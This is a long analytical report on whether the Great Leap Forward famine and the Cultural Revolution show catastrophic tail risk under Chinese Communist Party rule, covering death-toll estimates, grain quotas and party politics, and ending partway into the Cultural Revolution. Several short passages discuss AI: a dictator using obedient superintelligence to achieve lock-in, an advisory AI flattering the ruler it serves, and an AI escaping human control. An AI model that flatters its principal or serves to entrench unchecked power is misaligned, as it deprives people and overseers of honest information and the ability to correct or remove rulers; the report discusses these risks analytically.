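# The Mao-Era Catastrophes as Evidence of Tail Risk Under Chinese Communist Party Rule, and What AI Could Change

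## The argument and the background it needs

Mao Zedong led China from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 until his death in 1976. During that time, his government caused two disasters. The Great Leap Forward, a campaign begun in 1958 to collectivise farming and rapidly industrialise the countryside, ended in the deadliest famine on record, which killed tens of millions of people. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966 against supposed enemies in the party and society, brought a decade of purges and violence.

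Some writers on artificial intelligence treat these events as evidence about the future. They claim that rule by the Chinese Communist Party carries a small chance of another disaster on that scale, which a leader would start for doctrinal reasons and nobody around him could stop. Advanced AI could increase that chance by making the leader harder to stop. Someone can hold this view and still expect Chinese government to be competent and uneventful for the next fifty years.

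### Who rules China

China has ministries, courts, a legislature (the National People's Congress) and a premier who heads the cabinet, but the Communist Party has authority over all of them. The party has committees inside ministries, provinces, universities, state firms and most large private firms, and its personnel department fills every important post. A provincial governor answers to the provincial party secretary. The People's Liberation Army also belongs to the party and takes its orders from the party's Central Military Commission. Xi Jinping's power comes from his posts as general secretary of the party and chairman of that commission. The state presidency, which he also holds, carries little power of its own.

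On paper, the party's leaders get their authority from the larger bodies that elect them. Every five years, some 2,300 delegates to a party congress elect the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members and 170 alternates who cannot vote. Most committee members are provincial leaders, ministers and generals. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, which had 24 members when the last congress met in 2022, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership. The Standing Committee chosen that year had seven members, including the general secretary, the premier, the head of the legislature and the head of the party's discipline inspectors.

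In practice, authority flows from the top down. The top leaders settle the lists of names before the elections, and the full Central Committee meets only about once a year. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) describes one such session. In late October 2026, 162 full members and 117 alternates met in Beijing for four days. The Politburo, which they formally elect, presided. Xi presented a report on the Politburo's work, and the members unanimously approved of it. The Central Committee also has the formal power to replace a general secretary, but Deng Xiaoping and a circle of party elders decided to remove Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989 before the committee met.

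The same formal bodies can exist under very different ways of ruling. The Chinese Communist Party had a Central Committee, a Politburo and a Standing Committee under Mao, as it does now. Under collective leadership, a small group of senior leaders decides jointly, and the top leader is first among equals. Under personal rule, no colleague or body can overrule or remove the top leader.

| Years | Leader | Basis of power |
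|---|---|---|
| 1949–1976 | Mao Zedong | Party chairman until his death |
| 1976–1978 | Hua Guofeng | Mao's chosen successor; kept the title of chairman until 1981 but lost control to Deng by the end of 1978 |
| 1978–1989 | Deng Xiaoping | Never headed the party, but outranked the men who did; chaired the military commission from 1981 to 1989 and kept great influence into the 1990s |
| 1989–2002 | Jiang Zemin | General secretary; held on to the military commission until 2004 |
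| 2002–2012 | Hu Jintao | General secretary for two terms; gave up the party and military posts together |
| 2012– | Xi Jinping | General secretary and military chairman; began a third term in 2022 |

The next party congress will meet in the second half of 2027. Observers widely expect Xi, who is 73, to seek a fourth term there (Loo 2026, *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). A full fourth term would bring him to twenty years as leader, compared with Mao's twenty-seven.

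### Tail risk and catastrophe

A tail risk is a low-probability outcome so severe that it accounts for most of the expected harm. Suppose one government makes policy mistakes that kill 10,000 people every year. Another kills nobody in a normal year, but each year it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a disaster that kills 10 million. A thousandth of 10 million is 10,000, so the average harm is the same.

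Over fifty years, the first government kills 500,000 people. The second has about a 95% chance (0.999 to the 50th power) of killing no one, and in that case most historians would rate it the better government by far. In the other 5% of cases, it kills at least 10 million.

So fifty years without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance is one in 500 rather than one in 1,000, the average harm doubles to 20,000 deaths a year, but the chance of fifty years without a catastrophe falls only from 95% to 90%. This yearly chance is called the hazard rate, and it means the chance that an event begins in a given year if it is not already under way. The whole argument about China depends on the hazard rate, and a short record leaves it very uncertain.

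Deaths from mass violence tend to be concentrated in a few episodes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (two online forums where people discuss AI risk), lists 116 episodes since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. They killed 266 million people in total, and the ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%. Estimating the danger from a typical episode would therefore miss most of the deaths.

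In this report, a catastrophe is a man-made disaster that kills at least one million people within about ten years. The threshold is arbitrary, but historians can at least try to count the deaths. A famine caused by policy qualifies whether or not anyone wanted people to starve. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* leaves accidental famines out of its ranking because deliberate killing reveals more about what rulers want and so better predicts what they will do. The law separates murder from manslaughter for a similar reason. This report includes accidental famines because excluding them would leave out most of the Mao-era dead, and because rulers are still responsible for famines they cause by mistake.

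The threshold also leaves out a great deal of misery, so a government could be very bad to live under without ever coming near it. The same essay gives the example of North Korea, where it puts the deaths of recent decades at a few hundred thousand, which is below the threshold. Yet nearly half of the country's 26 million people are malnourished, and the state runs a network of political prison camps. In China, the threshold leaves out, for example, the forced abortions and sterilisations of the one-child policy, the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and much of the harm the Cultural Revolution did to people who survived it.

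### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wanted to persuade Americans that their country had to stay ahead of China in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and argues from history instead. The party, he writes, still worships Mao, whose rule left "40 to 80 million victims" of starvation, persecution, prison labour and execution (historians dispute the upper end). He also cites the camps in Xinjiang, the crushing of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and Xi's open-ended tenure.

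Aschenbrenner also argues that a dictator with superintelligence could command robotic soldiers and police who never disobey, so he would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. Earlier dictatorships all ended eventually, but this one might not. Aschenbrenner gives no probability for any of this and allows that the party might behave responsibly, but he argues that the history of such rulers makes it unwise to rely on that.

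Most talk in America about beating China at AI does not rely on Mao's record. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to Donald Trump just after the January 2025 inauguration. Wang wrote that America had to win "the AI War". This appeal to rivalry between states would work equally well if the Great Leap Forward had never happened.

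Forum users have examined the historical claim more closely. In the spring of 2025, a LessWrong user who was neither American nor Chinese asked, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work; USG is the American government). Aschenbrenner and the heads of AI companies seemed to take it for granted that CCP AGI would be worse, and the user asked whether anyone had written down a justification. Several replies pointed to American voters, courts and newspapers as checks on a reckless project, and one expected Chinese censorship to hide early warnings. Others cited America's own record of violence, or doubted that the differences between political systems would matter much to a superintelligence.

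One participant in that thread granted that the party had committed far larger crimes against its people within living memory, but called it "a very different organization than it was at its worst". Another was unsure whether they preferred their own government to China's, but still expected "a lot more variance in possible outcomes" from a Chinese lead, with very good and very bad outcomes both more likely. That expectation is the tail-risk claim, which concerns the spread of outcomes and not their average.

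People posting on the two forums in 2026 have not settled the question. Some favour an American lead, mainly because they expect an open society to keep revising its morals. Others are ambivalent, suggesting that a party so anxious to keep power might be quicker than Washington to shut down an AI that escaped human control.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* does not fully support either side of the argument. It places Mao's regime among the ten worst atrocities since 1800 and treats fanatical ideology as a major driver of eight of the ten. But it also says that the present party dropped Mao's fanaticism long ago in favour of pragmatic technocracy, though it remains authoritarian and enforces ideological conformity. In *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, a thread that a Chinese dissident opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor worries about the ruler's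 own judgement. The contributor writes that old dictators tend to grow more paranoid, and that a ruler who can invoke an AI's authority may act more boldly because citizens will find the AI's decisions almost impossible to challenge.

### The argument in six premises

These writers supply parts of an argument but leave readers to put them together. The full argument has six premises and concludes that an unchecked Chinese leader with advanced AI would pose a greater risk of catastrophe than China's record since 1976 suggests. This conclusion is about China alone. Using it to justify preferring an American lead requires a further claim, that the matching risk in the United States is smaller, and much of the forum quarrel is really about that claim.

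1. The catastrophes were extreme. The death tolls have to be enormous even at the low end of serious estimates, and they have to be counts of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected had normal mortality continued. China in the 1950s was a poor country where many people died young. A raw count of everyone who died in the famine years would blame Mao for people who would have died under any government. The two events need not have been equally deadly, since even one of them would show that the tail exists.

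2. Ideology and personal rule caused them. A policy is ideologically driven when leaders adopt it or keep it up because of a doctrine about how society must be remade, against available evidence of harm. So there must have been evidence within the leaders' reach, and doctrine must explain why they pressed on, better than ignorance, bad weather or ordinary ambition would. Personal rule must explain why nobody stopped them. If drought and poverty did most of the killing, the famine is a poor guide to a rich China. If Mao's character did most of it, the lesson is about Mao more than about the party.

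3. Constraints built after 1976 lowered the risk. This is a concession to the party, but the argument depends on it, because taking away a constraint matters only if the constraint was doing something. There are two ways it could have worked. A check is anything that makes it costly or impossible for a leader to start a disastrous policy. Correction is the process by which a disastrous policy stops once it has begun. The premise needs signs that term limits, retirement rules and shared decisions did one or the other. The rival explanation for the calm is that Mao was dead and none of his successors wanted another Great Leap.

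4. Those constraints can be removed. A leader's long tenure does not prove this by itself. His colleagues must have lost, or be able to lose, the power to refuse him and to replace him. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers a general reason to expect that they can. An autocrat who wants total control mainly has to strengthen machinery that already exists, whereas a would-be tyrant in a democracy must first take apart a whole system of checks.

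5. AI could remove the checks that remain. Mao needed people: soldiers, police, village officials to collect the grain. The premise requires AI that can do enough of their work, that obeys the leader in person and not the party or the engineers, and that arrives while someone is in a position to use it this way. At the extreme lies lock-in, a state of affairs in which nobody can displace a ruler or a set of values any longer. If the leader cannot control the AI either, the danger is real but it is a different danger.

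6. AI would not itself prevent the mistakes. A ruler with honest harvest figures and superb advice might never have let the villages starve. For the premise to hold, something must spoil that help. Officials might feed the system false data, or the system might flatter the man it serves. Or he might hear the truth and carry on, because the doctrine matters more to him than the dead.

The conclusion could hold even if the last premise is half wrong, because AI might lower the hazard rate while raising the death toll. Suppose the imaginary government, with its yearly one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10 million people, gets good advice from AI that halves the chance to one in two thousand. But suppose the leader's new security also means that nobody can stop a disaster once it starts, so it kills 50 million. The expected toll rises from 10,000 deaths a year to 25,000, even though the government's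 record looks cleaner than before because disasters are rarer.

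## The Great Leap Forward famine

China's harvests grew almost every year between 1949 and 1957, but the country was still very poor. Its income per head in 1957 was the lowest of 69 countries in one standard set of national accounts, according to Ó Gráda's *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), a review of the historian Frank Dikötter's book on the famine. Mao wanted to escape this poverty quickly. In November 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to overtake the United States in fifteen years, and Mao answered that China would overtake Britain in the same time. He had little machinery or money for this and would have to rely on the labor of about 500 million peasants.

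### Critics, communes and steel

Earlier in 1957 the party had invited criticism and received more than it wanted. According to an essay from the Association for Asian Studies, scientists spoke up first, followed by writers, students and ordinary people. Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin and the Hungarian uprising, both in 1956, had turned Mao against this kind of openness. On 8 June 1957 the party announced the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which targeted the people who had spoken up.

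After that, officials knew they could be punished for criticism. The campaign also left the government with fewer experts. According to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), the party sent many able bureaucrats away for re-education in 1958, which left fewer statisticians to estimate the 1959 harvest.

In April 1958, officials in Suiping County, in the central province of Henan, set up an experimental people's commune. They abolished private plots and fed everyone from communal kitchens. Mao liked the idea, and in August the Politburo extended it to the whole countryside. By the end of the year China had about 25,000 communes, averaging 5,000 households each.

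Peasant families therefore lost every private means of getting through a bad year. They could no longer own land, store grain, sell food on a market or move somewhere with more to eat. They ate what the commune's kitchen served. Survivors remember large helpings at first. But only the state could now make up for a bad harvest, and if it miscalculated, families had nothing to fall back on.

The same August meetings set a target of doubling steel output within the year. Villagers built small furnaces and melted down whatever metal they had, including their cooking pots. The country reached its target of 10.7 million tons, but more than 3 million tons of it was useless. Meanwhile, 21 million people joined the state's non-farm payroll in 1958. Each drew a grain ration, and many had previously grown food, so the villages had to feed more people with fewer workers.

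The weather in 1958 was good and the crop was large, but some of it rotted in the fields because the workers needed to harvest it were making iron. Mao also promoted new farming methods, such as planting seedlings several times closer together than usual. This method relied on the false theory that plants of the same kind do not compete, and it reduced yields.

### Imaginary harvests

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) found in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* that local officials competed to inflate grain yields, telling Mao what he wanted to hear about the Leap. People who attended party meetings at the time remembered figures up to ten times the true harvest.

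These reports did so much damage because Beijing based its grain collection on them. Under a system called procurement, villages had to sell fixed quotas of grain to the state at fixed prices. The state used the grain to feed the cities, build reserves and pay for imported machinery through exports. In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, the state took 15% of the grain in 1957, 19% in 1958 and 24% in 1959. The harvest fell from 142 million tons in 1958 to 123 million in 1959.

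Planners who believed in the surplus moved land from grain to cotton and sugar and sped up grain exports. The government expected its granaries to hold 25 million tonnes in 1960, but they held a little over 6 million.

### The Lushan meeting

Mao knew by the end of 1958 that the Leap was killing people. Bernstein (2006), in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, describes how Mao condemned officials that autumn for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. Mao understood that this happened partly because officials were so afraid of being labeled rightists that they put production ahead of people's lives. Early in 1959 he compared the party's treatment of the peasants with that of Stalin, who had "drained the pond to catch the fish". But he wanted to stop the abuses while continuing the Leap.

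In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries at the time, recalls in Time's *No Dissent* (1999) that the mood was upbeat at first and that he expected the Central Committee to amend the radical policies. Then Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a personal letter cautiously criticising the Leap.

Mao took it as an attack. He opened his speech to the meeting on 23 July by saying, "I have taken sleeping-pills three times, but I can't get to sleep," according to the text published as *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959). In a passage printed in his *Selected Works*, he ridiculed people who seized on a shortage of pork, soap or women's hair-grips to declare that the leaders had done badly. He also complained that these critics had sat through one conference after another with "not a murmur". The complaint had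 some basis, but Mao had spent two years making criticism dangerous.

Mao dismissed Peng, gave the defence ministry to Lin Biao and launched a nationwide campaign against "rightist opportunism". The party purged or punished more than 3 million of its members. In Anhui province, Zhang Kaifan, a deputy governor, had heard rumours of famine and objected to the provincial leader's farm policies. Mao labelled him a member of Peng's "anti-Party" clique, and he lost his post.

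Ó Gráda reads Peng's protest as mainly against the follies of the Leap's first phase, rather than a warning of famine. But the timing of his fall was disastrous. The state collected the 1959 harvest in October and November, and the worst starvation came in the following winter and spring. Meng and colleagues think that if the other leaders had believed Peng in July, they could have lowered that autumn's quotas and reduced deaths. Instead, Peng was disgraced, and any official who then reported a shortage was repeating his views.

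### The winter of 1959–60

The Leap restarted just as the harvest failed. Weather was partly to blame, though researchers dispute how much. Many leaders refused to believe that output had dropped, and argued that if it had, local officials must be enforcing the collective system too weakly. Party officials searched for grain they suspected peasants of hiding and took complaints of hunger for a trick to keep grain from the state.

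The kitchens ran out of food in the early months of 1960. Villagers ate unripe crops from the fields, which was illegal. Old people and small children died in the greatest numbers. In Xinyang, in southern Henan, one person in eight died, according to ChinaFile. A party official's secretary there remembered seeing a hundred corpses in one village and another hundred in the next. Some people starved at the doors of grain warehouses. A reporter for the state news agency, Xinhua, saw bodies in the ditches from the window of a long-distance bus. He didn't write about them because he had seen what happened to people who told the truth.

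Disease causes most of the deaths in most famines, but most victims of this one died of hunger itself. The state that starved its own villages had been unusually good at public health for such a poor country. Before the Leap, it had almost eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera and had immunised people on a large scale. Ó Gráda suggests that this may have changed what people died of, and that controls on movement may also have kept infections from spreading.

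The famine was much worse in some provinces than in others. Zhao and Reimondos (2012), in *The Demography of China's 1958-61 Famine*, give the official death rates by province. In Anhui, the rate rose from 9.1 deaths per thousand people in 1957 to 68.6 in 1960. In Sichuan, it was 47 in 1959 and 54 in 1960. The rate in the worst-hit province was ten times that in some others.

### The retreat

The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had already died. It sent recently recruited industrial workers back to their villages and cut food rations in the cities, though usually not below what people needed to survive.

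In late October, graphic reports from Xinyang reached Mao. He was "visibly shaken", according to Dikötter, whose account Ó Gráda follows here. Mao blamed counter-revolutionaries, but he also had abusive cadres removed. That same month, under pressure from critics of the Leap, he ordered a million workers in Gansu province to move from industry back to farming. Later concessions let families cook at home again and grow sweet potatoes on small strips of their own, and officials sometimes ignored the black market. In January 1961 Mao told the Central Committee that building socialism should take half a century. That year the state sent large amounts of grain into the countryside and began importing it, mainly from Australia and Canada.

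Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, supported the Leap until April 1961, when a visit to his home village in Hunan quickly turned him into a fierce critic. In January 1962, at the Seven Thousand Cadres Conference in Beijing, he told officials from across the country that the disaster had been three parts natural and seven parts man-made, a formula he had heard from peasants in Hunan. He conceded that much of Peng's letter had been accurate, but he did not clear Peng's name. Mao acknowledged some responsibility and left the daily running of the country to Liu and Deng Xiaoping. That summer, as Mirsky recounts in his review of Yang Jisheng's *Tombstone*, Liu warned Mao that "history will record the role you and I played" in starving so many people.

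The retreat needed Mao's consent, since nobody outvoted or removed him. His colleagues pressed him, and the reports from Xinyang were hard to dismiss. He also had less and less to gain by refusing, because by 1960 villagers had eaten their seed grain and were too weak to farm properly, and the countryside could not have kept supplying the cities at the same rate. The retreat began about fifteen months after Lushan and two years after Mao had first acknowledged that people were starving.

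Historians disagree about how much of that delay was due to ignorance. Ó Gráda thinks the leaders discovered the scale of the famine late. China had no all-seeing secret police like the Soviet Union's, and Beijing relied on regional bosses whom it barely monitored. Mao's doctor doubted that Mao really knew what was happening, and even the China experts at the British embassy had no idea. Ó Gráda calls this culpable ignorance and reckless miscalculation, which he distinguishes from deliberately starving people. Bernstein, whose subtitle is *A Study in Wilfulness*, puts more weight on Mao's will. In his account, Mao had heard about the deaths of 1958 but revived the Leap anyway.

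Both can be right. Mao may not have known how many people were dying in February 1960, but he had done a great deal to keep himself from finding out. He had punished Peng and cut Politburo Standing Committee meetings from two a week to six a year. Provincial leaders also blocked information coming down from Beijing. Zeng Xisheng, who ran Anhui, refused to pass on orders that would have moderated the Leap, including some from Mao himself.

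### Counting the dead

Researchers who estimate the excess deaths are unsure both of how many people died and of what normal mortality would have been.

The simplest way to estimate the death toll uses the official national death rates, which were 10.8 per thousand in 1957, 12.0 in 1958, 14.6 in 1959, 25.4 in 1960 and 14.2 in 1961. If 1957 was a normal year, the excess over the next four years adds up to 23 per thousand, or about 15 million deaths in a population of about 660 million. Most demographers think this is too low, because local officials missed many deaths even in good years and had strong reasons to hide them in 1960.

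Censuses let demographers estimate deaths without relying on the death registers. In outline, they take the population counted in 1953, add everyone born before the next census in 1964, and subtract the population counted in 1964 to get the number who died. The births come from a survey in 1982, in which interviewers asked women about every child they had borne and whether it was still alive. The survey covered more than 310,000 women and 830,000 children. Zhao and Reimondos rate it, along with a larger survey in 1988, among the best ever conducted, and they consider the answers free of the deliberate cover-up that distorted other records. The surveys miss families in which every woman had died, because nobody was left to interview.

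In the 1980s, Ansley Coale, Judith Banister, and Basil Ashton and colleagues used the 1982 survey to estimate the toll. Peng Xizhe used birth and death records from 14 provinces. Jiang Zhenghua used population surveys. Many state institutions reviewed his work, but the National Bureau of Statistics did not endorse a figure because it considered the subject too complicated.

Later researchers turned to local records. Cao Shuji, a historian in Shanghai, collected figures for about a thousand counties from gazetteers, the official local histories that counties and prefectures publish. Yang Jisheng, a retired Xinhua reporter whose father died in the famine, used his contacts to get into closed party archives, as Johnson explains in *Finding the Facts About Mao's Victims*. The government banned the resulting book, *Tombstone*. The records Yang found are an excellent source on what happened, but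 his death toll relies on the estimates of Cao and others, so it does not independently confirm them.

Dikötter's book draws on reports by local governments and by teams that Beijing sent to investigate, according to The New York Review of Books. To get his total, he raised Cao's figure by well over a third, because archive reports gave higher numbers than the gazetteers did.

| Researcher | Excess deaths (millions) | Basis |
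|---|---|---|
| Dikötter | at least 45 | Cao's figure, adjusted upwards from archive reports |
| Yang | 36 | Archives and earlier estimates |
| Cao | 32.5 | Local gazetteers |
| Ashton and colleagues; Banister | 30 | Censuses, registers and the 1982 survey |
| Coale | 27 | Censuses, registers and the 1982 survey |
| Peng Xizhe | 23 | Birth and death records from 14 provinces |
| Jiang | 17 | Population surveys |
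| Sun Jingxian | 3.7 | Population statistics, adjusted for registration errors |

Much of the disagreement comes from the assumed normal death rate. Dikötter assumes 10 per thousand. In a population of 660 million, assuming 15 instead would lower a four-year toll by about 13 million. Ó Gráda finds 10 implausible because he thinks the rate was about 25 just after the revolution. If the Communists had cut it to 10 within a decade, they would have saved more than 30 million lives before the famine began. The political scientist James C. Scott is less critical of Dikötter, writing in the London Review of Books that 45 million is some 10 million above most experts' estimates but "not preposterous".

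At the other extreme, Sun Jingxian, a mathematician at Shandong University, argues that most of the apparent population loss came from registration errors. By his count, 30 million peasants moved to the cities between 1956 and 1959, but only 18 million of them cancelled their registration at home, so the government counted nearly 12 million people twice. When it sent people back to the countryside in the early 1960s, more than 13 million dropped off the city registers without registering in a village. He also thinks that clerks in the famine years recorded 6.75 million deaths from earlier years.

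Errors like these surely occurred, but Sun attributes too much to them. Women in the fertility surveys reported a sharp rise in deaths among their own children, and their answers did not depend on clerks' records. The official death rates for Sichuan imply more than 6 million excess deaths there, so late paperwork on the scale Sun proposes would barely account for that province alone. Mao himself seems to have given a higher figure than Sun does. According to a declassified CIA report, he told the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery in 1961 that unnatural deaths in 1960–61 had exceeded 5 million.

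Ó Gráda reports that specialist demographers' estimates range from 18 million to 32.5 million deaths, which is the safest range to use. Sun's figure would still make the famine a catastrophe by this report's threshold of one million deaths, so the first premise of the argument does not depend on which estimate is right.

Some larger figures include births that never happened, which should not be counted as deaths. Yang, for example, adds 40 million lost births to his 36 million deaths to get a population loss of 76 million. Other estimates of the shortfall in births run from 15 million to 30 million. At 1957 rates, a woman would have had 6.4 children in her lifetime, but by 1961 that had fallen to 3.3, partly because many couples had postponed marriage or children.

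The party has changed its account of the famine. In the 1960s its propaganda blamed bad weather and corrupt local officials, and it called the period the "Three Years of Natural Disasters". In 1981 it mainly blamed the mistakes of the Leap and of the campaign that followed Lushan, and also cited natural disasters and the break with the Soviet Union. Since then it has called the period the "Three Years of Difficulty".

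### Why villages starved when there was enough grain

On paper, the countryside had enough food to prevent mass starvation even after the state took its share. Meng and colleagues subtracted procurement from the harvest in their 19 provinces and divided the remainder by the rural population, which gave 2,329 calories per person per day in 1959. They estimate that the average villager needed 804 calories to stay alive and 1,871 to do heavy work or, for a child, to grow properly. To reduce the average to 804 calories, the state would have had to take 73% of the harvest, about three times the recorded share.

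So some villages must have kept far less grain than others. This fits the death rates, which varied much more between provinces during the famine than in other years. Surprisingly, Meng and colleagues found higher death rates in the rural areas that grew more grain per person.

They could not trust the harvest figures, which officials had inflated, so they estimated what each province could have grown from its temperature, rainfall, soil, land area and rural population, using the years outside the Leap to work out how these affect output. Death rates had no clear relation to productivity in normal years, but during the famine, a province one standard deviation more productive than another had a death rate about half a standard deviation higher. The link appears in 1959 and 1960 and disappears by 1961, when the state was sending relief.

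Data on 511 counties from the 1990 census provide a check. Counties with a good climate and soil for grain had unusually few surviving people born around the time of the famine. This is consistent with a worse famine there, because hunger kills infants and prevents births, and officials in 1960 could not have tampered with the 1990 data. Greater zeal for the Leap does not explain the pattern. On several measures, including steel output and the use of communal kitchens, the productive provinces were no more zealous than the others, and on some they were less so.

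Meng and colleagues blame the way the state set its grain quotas. The government tried to take all the grain a village would produce beyond what it needed for food and seed, so more productive villages had to hand over a larger share of their crop. It also fixed the amount in advance and did not lower it when the crop failed. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based quotas on crops from two or more years earlier.

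An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Two villages have the same population, and each person needs 165 kg of grain a year to survive. The state sets quotas that should leave everyone with 200 kg, but both harvests come in 10% short.

| Kg of grain per person | Productive village | Poorer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 220 |
| Fixed quota | 200 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 360 | 198 |
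| Left to eat | 160 | 178 |

The two villages keep an average of 169 kg per person, which is enough, but the productive village starves. The bad harvest costs it 40 kg per person and the poorer village only 22 kg, while both quotas stay the same. If the state instead took the planned percentages of the actual harvest, both villages would keep 180 kg per person and the cities would go short. False reports make the village's shortage worse. If the productive village's leader promised 440 kg per person and the state raised the quota by 40 kg, his village would have 120 kg left.

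To measure the effect of rigid quotas, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest planners would have expected in each province and compared it with what the province probably produced. Between 1954 and 1964, death rates were roughly flat where the harvest met expectations and rose where it fell short. The economists then calculated how many people would have died if every province's harvest had matched its target, which is equivalent to letting quotas adjust. The rigid quotas account for 32% to 43% of the excess deaths, depending on what else the economists controlled for. Politics also made the quotas more harmful during the famine. Villagers lost 0.7 kilograms of food for each kilogram of shortfall, compared with about half a kilogram in other years.

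These percentages are rough. They combine the harm from taking too much grain with the harm from sending relief too late, because the two cannot be separated in the data. The sample also leaves out Sichuan. Meng and colleagues say the provinces in their sample had 87% of all famine deaths, but that is hard to reconcile with other estimates. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* puts the total at 36 million deaths, 10.3 million of them in Sichuan.

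The claim that there was plenty of food is also weaker than it looks. Ó Gráda warns that the official harvest figures may still contain some of the Leap's exaggerations and may refer to unhusked grain, which provides less food than the same weight of husked grain. The survival line of 804 calories a day is also very low, equal to about 82 kg of grain a year. The average villager had 237 kg in 1959, so a village's grain per person had to fall to about a third of that average before its people counted as starving. A bad harvest and a quota based on the true harvest would rarely have caused so large a drop, so exaggerated reports, confiscations and waste probably caused much of the rest of it.

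In his own research, which relies on official harvest data, Ó Gráda found that the famine hit hardest in China's poorest regions and in those where the harvest fell most. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding about productive areas, because farmers can grow a lot of grain per head and still be very poor, especially when the state buys the grain at a price it sets.

After the famine, the government still set grain quotas in advance but made them much lower. It took almost 30% of the national harvest in 1960 and about 10% in 1965, and the share stayed below 20% for the next twenty years. Meng and colleagues suspect that policymakers had realized they could not learn in time how much each village had harvested, and so lowered the quotas to leave villages enough grain to survive the government's mistakes.

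## The Cultural Revolution

Because of the famine, Mao lost much of his control over daily government to Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping. In 1966 he called on students, and then workers, to attack the party they were running. Officials and soldiers soon joined the fight. More than a million people died, most of them killed by the authorities who had come in to restore order. The party did not repudiate the Cultural Revolution until after Mao's death.

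### Why Mao started it

Mao's stated reason for the Cultural Revolution was doctrinal: he believed that the Soviet Union under Khrushchev had turned back towards capitalism because its own party leaders had changed sides, and that the same could happen in China. In a circular of 16 May 1966, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (1966) warned that "representatives of the bourgeoisie" had sneaked into the party, the government and the army and would seize power when conditions were ripe. It said that the leadership was training some of them as its successors, "persons like Khrushchev, for example, who are still nestling beside us".

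Most of the circular concerned a quarrel over a play. Wu Han, a historian and deputy mayor of Beijing, had written it about Hai Rui, an honest Ming dynasty official who loses his post after taking the peasants' side. Mao's supporters read it as a defence of Peng Dehuai, the minister Mao had dismissed at Lushan in 1959 for criticising the Great Leap. Peng Zhen, who ran Beijing, tried to keep the dispute academic and issued a report with the slogan "everyone is equal before the truth". The Central Committee called the slogan bourgeois and accused him of steering critics away from the real issue, which was Lushan. The first battle of the Cultural Revolution was therefore partly about whether Mao or Peng Dehuai had been right about the Great Leap.

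The other account of Mao's motives is about power. Khrushchev had denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Mao could imagine Liu doing the same to him. The essayist Gwern, reviewing Frank Dikötter's history of the period, describes the campaign as Mao's way to purge doubters who might tear down his reputation. The introduction to a teaching edition of the Central Committee's *Sixteen Points* (1966) likewise presents the campaign as an attack on Mao's enemies in the leadership, above all Liu and Deng.

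The two accounts are hard to separate because the same men threatened both Mao's doctrine and his position. A Chinese Khrushchev would both restore capitalism and denounce the old leader. But a struggle for power does not explain the scale of what followed. Mao had got rid of Peng Dehuai without any help from students, and he could have stopped once he had demoted Liu, which he had done by the end of August 1966. Nor does doctrine explain why so many of his targets had crossed him over the Leap. In the South China Morning Post in 2018, the political scientist David Shambaugh added a motive that overlaps with both accounts. He wrote that Mao deeply distrusted bureaucrats and spent his last twenty years fighting the institutions they had built.

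### The appeal to the students

In the May circular, the party's leaders also replaced a committee on culture headed by Peng Zhen with a Cultural Revolution Group. Its members were mainly radicals loyal to Mao, including his wife, Jiang Qing, so he now had a headquarters outside the normal party hierarchy. In June he had state radio broadcast the text of a poster in which staff at Peking University attacked the university's leaders. Students across the country began denouncing their teachers.

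On 8 August the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party (1966) adopted a sixteen-point decision that made the movement official policy. *Study the 16 Points, Know Them Well And Apply Them*, published in the party's English-language magazine, Peking Review, explained that in the spirit of the decision the masses had to liberate themselves and nobody could do it for them. So a provincial party secretary who tried to calm the students was now defying the Central Committee.

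The students organised themselves into groups called Red Guards. On 5 August 1966, pupils at a Beijing girls' school beat Bian Zhongyun, one of its senior teachers, to death. On 18 August, Song Binbin, a general's daughter who had written a poster against the school's leaders that June, tied a Red Guard armband on Mao at a rally in Tiananmen Square. Almost fifty years later, she apologised for failing to protect the school's leaders, according to Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese Red Guard Says Sorry For Death of Teacher*.

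The government then barred the army and police, the only forces that could have stopped the violence quickly, from intervening. The PLA General Staff and General Political Department's *Regulations Forbidding the Use of Military Force* (1966), a secret order that the party leadership approved on 21 August, barred troops from suppressing the student movement. The Ministry of Public Security gave the police a similar order the next day. By an official count, 1,772 people died in the violence in Beijing that August and September.

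Mao may not have expected much more than this. In June he told Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, that the movement would bring down several hundred or perhaps several thousand people, mostly in education, publishing and the arts. Shu Din (2026), in *The death toll of the Cultural Revolution*, thinks Mao was deliberately understating his plans.

### The party collapses from the inside

Andrew Walder, a sociologist at Stanford University, reconstructed the next stage in *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014), using official histories of 2,213 cities and counties that cover nearly all of China outside Tibet. Rebels seized power from just under half of these local governments in January 1967, and had done so in more than three-quarters by the end of March.

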